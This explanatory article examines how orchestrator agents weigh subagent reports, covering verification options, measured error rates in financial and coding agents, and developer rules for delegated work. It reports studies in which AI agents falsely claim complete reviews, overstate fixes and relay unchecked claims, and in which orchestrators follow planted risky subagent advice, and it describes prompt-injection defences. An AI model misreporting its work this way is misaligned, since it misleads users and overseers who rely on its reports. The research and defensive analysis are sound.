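# Treating Subagent Output as Claims: Labels, Spot-Checks and Full Verification

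## What does it mean to treat a subagent's report as a claim?

An AI agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal. It plans, acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives much the same definition. Many agents now hand parts of a task to other agents, often copies of the same model, which work in parallel and send back their findings. The agent that splits the task, delegates parts of it and uses the results is the orchestrator. An agent that takes on a part is a subagent, and the message it sends back is its report.

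A subagent's report describes searches the orchestrator did not run and files it did not open, so the orchestrator has to decide how far to rely on it. Treating the report as a claim means handling it as a careful person handles a colleague's statement, as something that may well be true but could be wrong. How much checking it needs depends on how often reports are wrong, how much harm an error would do, and how easily someone can look up the truth.

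### From brief to report

In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming work, for example, the orchestrator delegates a task by writing a brief. In the guide to its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, Anthropic warns developers that the brief is the only content the orchestrator passes down, so it has to include any file path, error message or earlier decision the subagent will need. According to the Claude Code documentation, the subagent also automatically receives its standing instructions, a snapshot of the code repository and usually the project's instruction files. It does not receive the conversation with the user, so it works from the orchestrator's version of the request, and an answer that fits the brief can still be wrong for the user.

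The subagent then works in its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. It may read dozens of files, run tests or search the web, and it may run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator. When its window fills up, Claude Code replaces older material with a summary, so after a long job a subagent may write its report partly from a summary of its own work.

A subagent sends only its final message back to the orchestrator and keeps its tool calls and their results. This is largely why subagents are useful. Anthropic recommends them for side tasks that would otherwise flood the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents. The orchestrator saves space because it does not see the evidence. If it read everything the subagent had read, it would still gain some speed from parallel work but lose most of the space saving.

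Claude Code also has a variant, the fork, which starts with a copy of the whole conversation. That copy includes the user's request, so an incomplete brief does less harm. The fork's report is no easier to assess, because, as with other subagents, only the result returns to the main conversation, without the tool calls.

The orchestrator may summarise a subagent's report again when it answers the user, and a subagent can by default start subagents of its own, down to three layers below the main conversation. A fact that a third-layer subagent finds in a file can therefore pass through three reports and a final answer before the user reads it. Each rewriting can drop a "probably" or an "as of last year", and the user is less able than the orchestrator to notice. Anthropic concedes that such workflows are no longer neatly visible as a single thread of actions.

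### Testimony and record

Suppose a subagent reports, "All 212 tests pass." The test program's output is a record made as the tests ran, but the subagent's sentence is testimony, which a reader can use only by relying on the subagent. The subagent could have written the same sentence after running half the test files, misreading the last line of the output, rewriting a failing test until it passed, or running nothing.

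Claude Code keeps a transcript of each subagent's work in a separate file, by default for 30 days, and anyone with access to the file can look up what the test program printed. The orchestrator can also resume most subagents with their history intact and ask another question, though the reply is another claim from the same subagent. The harness, the software that runs the agents and sets their limits, marks a report as partial if the subagent ran out of turns and notifies the orchestrator if a technical error ended the run. These signals don't depend on the subagent's word, but they only show how the run ended, and a run that ends normally can still produce a wrong answer.

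Even a complete transcript can repeat errors from the subagent's sources. If the subagent read a web page with the wrong date on it, the transcript will reproduce that date. A check therefore has to reach the primary source, which is the thing a claim is about or depends on, such as a file, a test output, a database row or an original document.

Checking a report also requires splitting it into claims, which are single statements that can be true or false and that someone can check separately. "Version 2.0 dropped support for the old file format, which broke the import job" contains two claims. The primary source for the first is the release notes, and for the second it is the job's error log. The right source also depends on how a claim is worded. A vendor's web page settles whether the page lists a price of $400, but it is only evidence of what the vendor charges, which an invoice would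 show. An omission is not a claim, so someone could confirm every statement in a report and still miss the one fact that mattered, unless the subagent had ruled it out in a sentence such as "no other program uses this file".

The verification status of a claim is whether anyone has checked it, who did so, and against what. This is separate from whether the claim is true. Many unverified claims are true, and a verified claim can be false if the verifier (the person, program or model that checked it) misread the source or if the source was wrong. A statement about verification status can itself be a claim. When a subagent writes "I checked every figure against the annual reports", the orchestrator can record that the subagent asserts a check, but it has not seen one.

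### Authority and truth

"Do not trust subagent output" can mean not obeying instructions in a subagent's report or not assuming that its contents are correct. Developers have answered the question of authority much more definitely than the question of truth.

Anthropic answers this question in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have and is also used to train them. The dated edition, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), appeared on 21 January, and the company's website carried the rule on subagents in June. The rule depends on a distinction between principals and everything else that enters a conversation. Principals are the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. Tool results, documents and search results are "conversational inputs",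 and Claude should treat any instructions in them as information, not as commands.

When a Claude model directs Claude subagents, it acts as their operator or user, so its brief carries authority. Whatever they return is a conversational input and carries no such authority. This holds even when the same model is in both roles, because whether a party counts as an operator or user depends on its role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity it is.

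One reason for such a rule is prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. A subagent may have opened web pages or files that nobody reviewed, and their text can end up in its report. Claude Code therefore delivers the report under a header to the effect that any instructions or approvals in it are the subagent's words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates system messages or mentions permission settings, and flags or neutralizes what it finds without removing or rewording anything. Anthropic states explicitly that the scan does not assess whether the content is malicious. Nor does it catch ordinary false statements, such as "the backup finished on Tuesday".

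OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, also ranks instructions. An earlier edition (OpenAI, 2025) assigns each instruction a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. In March 2026, OpenAI described this "Chain of Command" as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. A ranking of instructions doesn't cover statements such as "the backup finished on Tuesday".

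An orchestrator can therefore follow the authority rule and still do harm. Suppose a user asks it to delete unused files, and a subagent reports that three files are unused. The only instruction came from the user, who was entitled to give it. But if the orchestrator deletes the files and one turns out to feed a nightly job, it will have done harm because it believed a false claim.

If a subagent reports that the user has approved an action, such as a deletion, the report does not give the orchestrator permission, because a subagent cannot grant permission on the user's behalf. The report is also a factual claim, which the orchestrator can check at its source by looking through the conversation or asking the user.

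Anthropic asks Claude to use judgement about which inputs to trust. Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites. This advice is sound, but it does not cover where subagents fall between the two. A subagent's report is prose written by a model, unlike a compiler's output, which comes from applying fixed rules to code. In Claude Code both can reach the orchestrator as tool results, because the orchestrator starts a subagent by calling a tool. Within the report, a line that came from a compiler can look like one that came from a forum post. The orchestrator can apply Anthropic's advice to each claim if it can tell what the claim rests on, but the advice gives no clear answer for the report as a whole.

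Anthropic expects to give more detailed guidance on settings with several agents, and it warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. Training aims to make Claude follow the rule on authority, but it might not always do so, which is a reason to have the header and the permission checks as well.

### Four options and a report of 40 claims

Suppose a small charity asks an orchestrator which accounting package to buy. The orchestrator sends a subagent to research the market, and the subagent returns a report of 40 claims about prices, features, release dates and contract terms. Two of the claims are false. One is the release date of a package the charity would never choose. The other is the price of the package the subagent recommends, and the recommendation depends on it. The orchestrator does not know how many claims are false or which ones they are. The 5% error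 rate is invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

The orchestrator can do four things with a claim that it means to use.

- It can accept the claim and repeat it as fact. This costs nothing, and if the orchestrator does it with all 40, both errors reach the charity looking exactly like the true statements around them. Acceptance is not always careless. No agent could work if it re-examined every line that every tool returned.
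- It can pass the claim on with a label, which is a form of words or a data field that states the verification status, for instance "from a subagent's web research, not checked". This costs very little. Both errors still reach the charity, and a label on all 40 claims gives no hint as to which 2 are wrong. Its value depends on whether it survives the next handoff and whether the reader does anything differently because of it.
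- It can make a spot-check, comparing some of the claims with their primary sources and leaving the rest. If it checks 8 of the 40, it does a fifth of the work and may find both errors, one or neither. What a clean result implies about the other 32 claims is a matter of sampling arithmetic.
- It can check every claim. Forty sound checks against forty sound sources would find both errors. They would also use up part of what the orchestrator saved by delegating, though usually not all of it, since confirming a price on a known page takes less work than finding the page.

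These options apply to each claim separately, so an orchestrator can mix them within one report. In the charity's case, it could look up the price of the recommended package, accept the release dates and label the rest, which would take only one check. That works here because the recommendation so plainly depends on the price. In a longer report, the most important claim may be harder to identify.

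Asking a subagent whether it is sure counts as a check only if the subagent goes back to a primary source before answering. Sending a second subagent to check the claim also counts, and Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer subagent that starts a separate verifier for each of its findings. But the verifier's verdict is also a report. "Confirmed: the price is $400" is testimony about a check, and a third agent sent to confirm it would only return more testimony. The series ends only when the orchestrator looks at a primary source itself, for example by opening the vendor's price list, or decides to accept someone's word.

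## How often are subagent reports wrong, and what happens when they are believed?

The charity's imaginary report had 2 false claims in 40. Several research groups have measured real rates by checking each claim in agents' reports against sources or logs of the work. Most studied agents' final reports to people, not subagents' reports to an orchestrator. Both come from the same models, so the error rates are probably similar, though a subagent given too little detail about its task might make more false claims.

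The rates measure different things. Some count only claims that a source contradicts, while others also count claims that lack support, either because the checker found nothing to settle them or because the agent's own records don't support them. Rates also differ in whether they give the share of claims that are faulty or the share of reports with at least one faulty claim. The share of reports is usually much higher, because a report with 50 claims has 50 chances to contain an error.

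### Financial and factual research

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) audited answers to 230 questions that people had put to financial agents. The questions ranged from definitions and the contents of a book chapter to complete investment plans. Eighteen configurations answered every question. Each configuration combined a model with a harness and, in most cases, a set reasoning effort. The models included GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The 4,140 answers contained about 232,700 claims.

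An auditing agent running on DeepSeek V4 Flash gave separate verdicts on whether the answering agent's trace (its record of searches, retrieved text and calculations) supported each claim and whether the evidence confirmed the claim, refuted it or left it open. The evidence included outside sources when the trace wasn't enough. Zhou and colleagues call a claim a hallucination only if the trace doesn't support it and the evidence refutes it. Financial experts who labelled samples of the claims agreed with the auditor on about 92% of both kinds of verdict, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

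*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents that wrote memos on 30 public companies over 12 quarters, using only a fixed bundle of official filings and earnings documents for each case. The 1,440 memos contained 77,272 claims. An automated verifier compared every claim with the same bundle, after checking that details such as the company, period, accounting basis and units matched. It marked a claim as refuted only if matching evidence directly contradicted it, and as unverified if it could not be settled from the bundle. Depending on the agent, 27% to 42% of claims got an intermediate label because the documents supported the main statement but not every detail.

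The table shows all four memo-writing agents and five of the 18 configurations that answered open questions, including the best and the worst. For the open questions, "refuted" covers only what Zhou and colleagues define as hallucinations.

| Task | Agent | Claims per report | Refuted claims | Unverified claims | Reports with a refuted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 1.36% | 0.9% |
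| Open questions | GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 2.41% | 3.0% |
| Open questions | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 56 | 0.40% | 3.29% | 16.5% |
| Open questions | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 1.37% | 41.7% |
| Open questions | Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 26.00% | 47.0% |
| Company memos | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 63 | 1.77% | 5.19% | 36.9% |
| Company memos | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 1.28% | 10.57% | 40.6% |
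| Company memos | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48 | 1.17% | 7.92% | 40.3% |
| Company memos | qwen3.8-flash | 53 | 1.19% | 6.71% | 41.1% |

All the rates of refuted claims are below the charity's 5%, most of them far below, but they can still leave many reports with at least one false claim. If each of a report's *n* claims is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 40 claims and an error rate of 1.5%, that is 45%.

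Real errors tend to cluster. The formula predicts that about 68% of Codex memos would contain a refuted claim, but only 37% did, because the faulty ones contained three refuted claims on average. Faulty memos from the other agents averaged about one and a half. An orchestrator that finds one error in a report therefore has some reason to suspect more.

A third of Codex's refuted claims (132 of 402) stated that a company had not disclosed a figure when the figure was in the documents. Such claims are hard for an orchestrator to check because they cite no page, so someone has to repeat the search to find the error.

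Both audits leave some false claims out of these rates. Zhou and colleagues don't count a false statement as a hallucination if the agent copied it faithfully from a bad source. One agent reported average inflation of roughly 3% between 1915 and 1970, a figure it took from someone's reading notes on a book, but the book gives about 2.5%. For Claude Opus 5.5 on Claude Code, the auditor found 40 of these inherited errors and about 50 hallucinations. Checking the reports only against the agent's trace would have missed more than two-fifths of the false claims the audit found.

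Luo and colleagues had people review 200 of the claims that the verifier had marked as refuted, and the reviewers agreed with the verifier on 188. Luo and colleagues also describe an audit of 500 claims marked as verified, which would show how many false claims the verifier missed, but the paper has unfilled placeholders where the results should be. The omission matters because verified claims outnumber refuted ones by more than 25 to 1. If just 2% of the verified claims were false, the number of known errors would rise by more than half for every agent.

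Lack of support in a subagent's trace is only weak evidence that a claim is false. In *AgenticFinBench*, between 43% and 91% of unsupported claims were true, depending on the configuration. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest hallucination rate, yet nearly 15% of its claims were true but had no evidence in its trace. An orchestrator that discarded every unsupported claim would lose a lot of correct information.

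The same model's error rate can also vary widely between harnesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had hallucinations in 13.0% of its answers on one harness and 41.7% on another, where its answers also contained nearly twice as many claims. The average share of answers with a hallucination rose with difficulty, from 12.2% on the simplest questions to 19.6% on the most complex. Both audits concern finance, which has official documents to check against. Rates in fields with poorer records could be quite different, and would be harder to measure.

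### Claims that the work is done

In programming, many of the claims are about what the agent itself did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared the reports with the preceding conversations and tool records, and another checked the annotations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

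The 37.24% rate is close to the figure for investment memos, but it measures something broader. It includes both claims that the records contradict and claims that go further than the records justify, without separating the two. If an agent tried a fix in only one case and said it works in every case, that claim would be unfaithful even if it were true. The rate also covers the sampled sessions as a whole, not any particular model.

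Yang and colleagues separately classified 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then withdrawn or corrected. The agent had overstated its success in 69.3% of them. For example, one agent added code to set up missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist before other components looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded all the database commands.

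On average, dealing with such a claim took 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. These figures cover only the errors that users noticed. Unnoticed errors add no time to the log but may cause more trouble later.

The log of a subagent's work often contains enough evidence to show that its report is unfaithful. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares a report with the log, and tested it on 419 of the sampled reports. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when they only asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

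In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' claims to have gone through all the files they were supposed to review, which a program can check exactly. They gave 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, review jobs such as a security audit of a billing service, and recorded 1,140 runs. All the files for a job fitted into each model's context window. The test was lenient, since a file counted as touched if the main agent or a subagent had read one distinctive line of it.

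The agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports from those incomplete runs. In 52.8% of them, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, which the log shows was false. In 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth it admitted that the review was incomplete. Explicit false claims therefore occurred in 35.9% of all runs.

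Models differed in whether they made false claims or left gaps unmentioned. Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of 100 runs but never left a gap unmentioned, whereas Grok 4.6 made 8 false claims and left 54 gaps unmentioned. An orchestrator that looked only for false statements would therefore greatly overrate Grok's reports.

In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required agents to delegate substantial parts of the review to subagents. Coverage rose, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file.

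*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, suggests that admissions of failure are more reliable than claims of success. All nine final reports that lacked support in the record claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. Four of the six unsupported reports on newly built agents were about code that had never run in its final form. In 13 of 33 runs of the benchmark's editing tasks, a statement by the delivered agent directly contradicted the logs or output files. These numbers are small, but they are a reason for an orchestrator to use more of its checks on claims of success than on admissions of failure.

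Developers report the problem in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic includes scores for false completion claims in its Claude 5 system cards, the safety documents that accompany a release. It also acknowledges that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it observed in GPT-5.6 during coding work.

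### What "17.2 times" measures

Once an orchestrator accepts a wrong claim, other agents may build on it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known figures for this effect: errors are amplified 17.2 times when agents work independently and 4.4 times when an orchestrator coordinates them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites both figures beside a theorem that defines amplification as the probability that the whole system fails divided by the probability that a single agent fails. Under that definition, a system of independent agents would fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

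Kim and colleagues' "trace-level" factor measures the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, which they estimated from the tokens in execution logs. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because single agents in the study failed on 53.4% of tasks. Even a system that failed on every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The factor is easy to misread because Kim and colleagues sometimes describe it as the spread of individual mistakes to the final output.

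Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis, planning and software repair. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs, for 260 combinations in all, and gave every design the same tools and total token budget. In the independent design, agents worked in parallel and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigned the work over several rounds and cross-checked the results before combining them.

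Only their task-level measure compares wrong answers, and they put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Average success rates were 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for the independent design and 46.3% for the centralised one. Joining unchecked reports, as the independent design does, therefore led to about 1.18 times as many failures as using a single agent. Adding an orchestrator, as the centralised design does, reduced that to about 1.01 times.

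These averages combine tasks with very different results. Using an orchestrator raised success in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because agents could research separate parts of a question in parallel. It lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2% in a planning game where each step depended on the last.

Kim and colleagues measured factual errors separately. Designs in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer in financial analysis. The independent design made 4.6% more than a single agent. This is decent evidence that cross-checking helps, but the orchestrator also divided up the work and ran extra rounds, so some of the difference may not come from checking. The trace-level factor did not predict task success on its own once the analysis accounted for other features of coordination.

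The theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* can still help estimate the value of an orchestrator's checks. It assumes that errors in different subtasks are independent and that one uncaught error makes the final result wrong. With four subagents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the final result is wrong 18.5% of the time, or 3.7 times as often as a single subagent. Under these assumptions, the ratio cannot exceed the number of subagents.

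If the orchestrator catches three-quarters of the errors, each subagent's effective error rate falls to 1.25%, and the combined result is wrong 4.9% of the time, about as often as a single unchecked subagent. The catch rate will be lower if a handoff drops the label on an unchecked claim, or if several subagents rely on the same faulty source and so appear to confirm one another. It also depends on how the orchestrator responds to evidence against a claim.

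### When the evidence disagrees

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, studied what orchestrators do with such evidence. They wrote 1,890 tasks in which an orchestrator works with up to four subagents, one of which is deliberately given a risky goal while the others serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so every change goes through a subagent it has authorised. They tested eight orchestrator models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, each under one or more of three harnesses, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

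In some runs, evidence from another subagent contradicted the risky subagent's recommendation. The orchestrators still adopted or carried out the recommendation in 72.0% of those cases, averaged over the 16 systems, with rates ranging from 48.0% to 100.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models in the test, did so in 48.6% of cases on one harness and 55.4% on another. A model judged the runs, and its verdicts on this measure agreed reasonably well with experts' verdicts on a sample of 96 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

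Mao and colleagues planted the bad advice, so the 72.0% does not measure how often orchestrators accept ordinary mistakes. A subagent that pursues a risky goal may argue for it more persistently than one that has misread a file. The contrary evidence also came from other subagents, so the orchestrator was often weighing one subagent's report against another's. It might have revised its conclusion more readily if it had opened the primary source. Still, the study shows that an orchestrator can receive a correct report and not act on it.

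Acting on contradicted advice did not always end badly. On one harness, Kimi K3 acted on such advice in 92.0% of cases but had the lowest score for final harm. Looking only at outcomes would have missed how weakly its decisions followed the evidence.

On that same harness, the orchestrator received no contrary evidence in 73.2% of tasks when it could choose how many subagents to consult, and in 48.8% when it had to consult all four. Orchestrators never reassigned the work in these tasks. Consulting all four raised the share of tasks with evidence against the risky advice from 16.2% to 35.2%, but also raised the share with evidence in its favour from 39.0% to 64.5%. When all four were consulted, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

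Orchestrators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a subagent of the same model family, compared with 3.3% when the correction came from another family. Even after receiving contrary evidence, they adopted the risky advice in 58.0% of tasks when the displayed model names were correct and in 69.9% when they were incorrect.

Mao and colleagues also tried requiring a check before any change to the workspace, with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. This improved six of their eight vulnerability measures on two harnesses but worsened six of the eight on the third. The third harness passed few subagent responses back to the orchestrator, and a safer response was visible in only 20.0% of its tasks, so the orchestrator had little to check against.

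The timing of the correction mattered even more. The risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks when all four subagents had responded and the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% when it corrected course only after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

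## What rules do developers give agents about delegated work?

Developers write rules to influence how much orchestrators rely on subagents' reports. These rules may be in the prompt that introduces the delegation tool, in a project's own standards, or in skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads when a task needs them. The rules fall into five design options, and many texts combine several.

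| Design option | Trigger | Evidence demanded | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust by default | None, applies to every report | None | Everything, unless something looks odd |
| Trust by type of claim | The kind of claim or task | Anything from none to an independent look at the raw evidence | Claims that someone puts in too lenient a category |
| Attribute everything | Passing on a finding | The finding's source and exact content | Whether the finding is true |
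| Demand evidence | A claim of success | A record, such as test output | Whether the record covers the whole claim |
| Check before reporting | A report or decision that relies on the claim | A look at the primary source | Omissions and any claims outside the check |

### Trust by default in Claude Code

One version of the prompt that explains delegation to Claude Code's orchestrator includes the sentence "The agent's outputs should generally be trusted". calvinfo (2025) posted an unofficial copy of this version on GitHub on 15 December, in *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code*. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the surrounding notes don't include any.

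The prompt recommends subagents mainly for searches, such as finding which file handles a particular task, and advises against using them to write code or run commands. Search errors are often easy to notice because the orchestrator usually opens the file next. But the subagents also had tools for editing files, and another note instructs the orchestrator to specify whether the subagent should write code or only do research, so the sentence on trust applied to both. Each subagent in this version returned one message and could not receive a follow-up, so the orchestrator could check a doubtful result only by inspecting it directly or starting a new subagent.

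The prompt also instructs the orchestrator to send the user a concise summary of the subagent's report, because the user cannot see it. If the orchestrator follows both instructions, the user receives the subagent's claims in the orchestrator's words and isn't told that nobody has checked them.

LangChain's *TASK_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, part of a toolkit for building agents, closely follows Claude Code's wording on parallel launches, the single return message and the summary for the user. So does git.secluded.site's *agent tool*, which contains the prompt for the coding agent Crush. This overlap doesn't show that either also adopted Claude Code's sentence on trust.

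The sentence is hard to date because calvinfo's copy has no version number. pyx123 (2025), in *Tools and system prompt of Claude Code*, copied a file of the same name and origin on 13 October, so the prompt was probably already some months old in December. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, an archive that a software company extracts from each release, records later versions more precisely. Its index for version 2.1.186, of 22 June 2026, shows that the delegation notes had changed by then. For example, they covered resuming a subagent, which the older prompt had ruled out. But the index describes each of more than 500 prompts in one line, so it does not show whether Anthropic kept, reworded or dropped the sentence on trust.

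By June, Claude Code also had contrary instructions. According to Piebald, the prompt for "coordinator mode", where an orchestrator manages worker agents, covered verifying delegated results. Another prompt required truthful reporting of outcomes. The old sentence is therefore poor evidence of Anthropic's current policy, even if it remains somewhere in the product.

#### The case for trusting reports

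Trusting subagents' output saves time. If four subagents each work for five minutes in parallel and the orchestrator then checks their claims one by one, the checks could easily take longer than the research. Anthropic also designs for speed elsewhere in the product. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents start without the project's instruction files and repository snapshot to keep research fast and inexpensive.

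Trusting subagents also keeps the orchestrator's context short, which Anthropic describes in its documentation as a main reason to delegate. The instructions for Claude Code version 2.1.81 (20 March 2026) apply this reasoning to forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of the conversation. As copied in jixiaxue 知识库's *Claude Code 完整系统提示词(System Prompt)* (2026), they forbid the orchestrator to read a running fork's transcript unless the user asks for a progress check. Reading it would bring the fork's tool output into the main context and defeat the purpose of forking.

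The same instructions tell the orchestrator to trust the notification that a fork has finished. That trust covers only the timing, so the orchestrator can still open a primary source afterwards to check the findings. The instructions also forbid it to invent or predict a fork's results before they arrive, since an orchestrator can misstate delegated work even when the subagent makes no mistake.

Trusting subagents is more reasonable when they are capable. In eight of the nine agent configurations tabulated earlier, auditors refuted fewer than 2% of claims. When errors are this rare, most of the claims rejected by even a fairly good verifier can be true. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and a verifier catches 9 of them but also wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. Only about 15% of its rejections are correct, and an orchestrator that removed every rejected claim would lose about 50 true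 claims along with the 9 false ones.

Extra rules can also get in the way. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Some of the old instructions had conflicted with one another or with users' requests, and the model had to work out which to follow. A rule to verify every report could cause similar trouble. Verification makes sense before a deletion, but it wastes effort when the orchestrator is only locating a function and is about to open the file anyway.

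#### The case against

The sentence on trust is a blanket rule, so the argument for fewer blanket rules also counts against it. It applies equally to "the function is on line 40" and "I reviewed every file". The orchestrator will discover an error in the first claim when it opens the file, but it may never have a reason to check the second. The file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues showed that claims like the second are also much less reliable than the low overall error rates suggest.

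Orchestrators may also trust subagents without being told to. Those tested by Mao and colleagues usually followed a subagent's risky advice even after seeing evidence against it, and an instruction to trust reports would make them more likely to do so.

Checking a subagent's output takes time and context, but that is mainly a reason not to check everything. Looking up one price or searching for one function name adds only a few lines to the context. Trusting output by default is therefore sensible for low-stakes searches, but it is a bad rule for claims that work is complete or that nothing is wrong.

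### Trust by type of claim

inference-sim's *Agent Trust Boundaries*, a standard for contributors to a software project, replaces general trust with three tiers:

- Trusted: file contents, search results, and output from build tools and linters (programs that scan code for likely mistakes). These need no further verification, because the tools produce them by fixed rules and fail visibly.
- Verify afterwards: edits to code, new files and other changes. Someone has to run the project's build and tests after the change.
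- Never trust: claims such as "all done", "0 issues found" or "coverage is complete", and judgements of how severe a problem is. A person or the orchestrator has to assess them independently, using evidence other than the agent's claim.

The project traces the tiers to three incidents. In one, a reviewing agent reported 0 critical and 0 important issues in a batch of changes that had 3 critical and 18 important ones. The team lead accepted the summary without reading the review. The standard now requires the orchestrator to count the issues in the raw review output. This count would catch a summary that doesn't match the review, but not an issue the reviewer missed. It also relies on the reviewer's severity labels, although severity judgements are in the never-trust tier.

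In another incident, a subagent added a field to a struct (a data structure with named fields) and reported that it had updated every place where the code creates one, but it had missed two. The program ran without an error message, using zero for the missing values. The remedy is to run a text search for the struct's name after any such claim. This check is unusually good because one quick command can test a claim about the whole codebase.

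In the remaining incident, an agent declared a review finished after one round, without repeating it to see whether the fixes had worked. inference-sim now requires a round with no critical or important findings, and the orchestrator has to verify that the round took place. Repeating the round prevents that error, but the evidence that a review is finished still consists of reviewers reporting no serious problems, and a reviewer with a blind spot could miss the same problem twice.

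The trusted tier is safe only if the orchestrator sees the tool's output directly. When a subagent runs a search, the orchestrator usually gets only the subagent's description of the result, which is itself a claim. A real search result can also mislead, because a search for a misspelled name will correctly return nothing. A single sentence may also contain several claims that need different treatment. For example, "I updated the configuration and all the tests pass, so the migration is complete" contains an edit to verify afterwards, a test result that someone should see, and a claim of completion that belongs in the never-trust tier.

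*The AI agent that deleted 474 of my files was right* (2026), a developer's post from August, scales the check to the possible harm. A task that only involved reading gets a plausibility check. A task that deleted hundreds of files, merged records or touched anything sensitive gets something closer to an audit, in which the developer looks at primary evidence and checks a sample of it directly. Tiers based on the type of claim don't account for the harm an error could do, so "Coverage is complete" gets the same treatment for a throwaway script as for a payment system.

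This rule uses human attention well, but reading can be as consequential as deleting. If a subagent wrongly reports that a file is unused, the harm occurs when the orchestrator acts on that report. The false price in the charity's report would also pass a plausibility check, because wrong prices usually look plausible. A better trigger is the harm that acting on the report could cause. The post comes close to this in its own test for how hard to check, which asks readers to work out how they would discover a subtle error in the summary and then do that.

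The same developer describes eight agents that each did its job correctly but left the project's notes out of date. The problem became clear only when someone read their reports together. A rule that sorts claims one at a time would not have revealed it.

### Attribution

An orchestrator can keep its own knowledge distinct from a subagent's claims without checking anything. *Agent Result Relay*, a skill for orchestrators, sets rules for doing this when they pass on a result. They must keep exact counts and the reasons for any failures, and refer to the subagent's full output file if there is one. If a subagent timed out while opening three web addresses, the orchestrator must not report that the pages are unavailable, nor may it change "not found" to "doesn't exist".

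The skill also separates observations from conclusions. Suppose a subagent finds no "timeout" field in a configuration file and concludes that the program will use its default of 30 seconds. The orchestrator should report that the file has no such field and that, according to the subagent, the default will apply, rather than simply reporting a timeout of 30 seconds.

That is a clear improvement, but it attributes only the conclusion. The orchestrator still presents the missing field as a fact. The skill's justification is that the observation is verifiable, but the orchestrator hasn't opened the file to verify it. A stricter rule would attribute both the observation and the conclusion until someone opens the file.

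The skill's final checklist doesn't require the orchestrator to test whether a result is true. If a subagent wrongly reports that 12 of 15 files passed, the orchestrator must repeat "12 of 15" exactly. Keeping the figure makes the claim easier to check later, but it may also make a false claim look more careful than "most files passed" would.

*Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, an item in the online guide *Effective Claude Code*, recommends that an orchestrator reporting a test result name the agent as the source and say that it confirmed the result by running the tests again. The user can then see who made the claim and how it was checked. An orchestrator that hasn't rerun the tests can still attribute the result to the agent, but it can't say it confirmed it.

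### Evidence and checks before reporting

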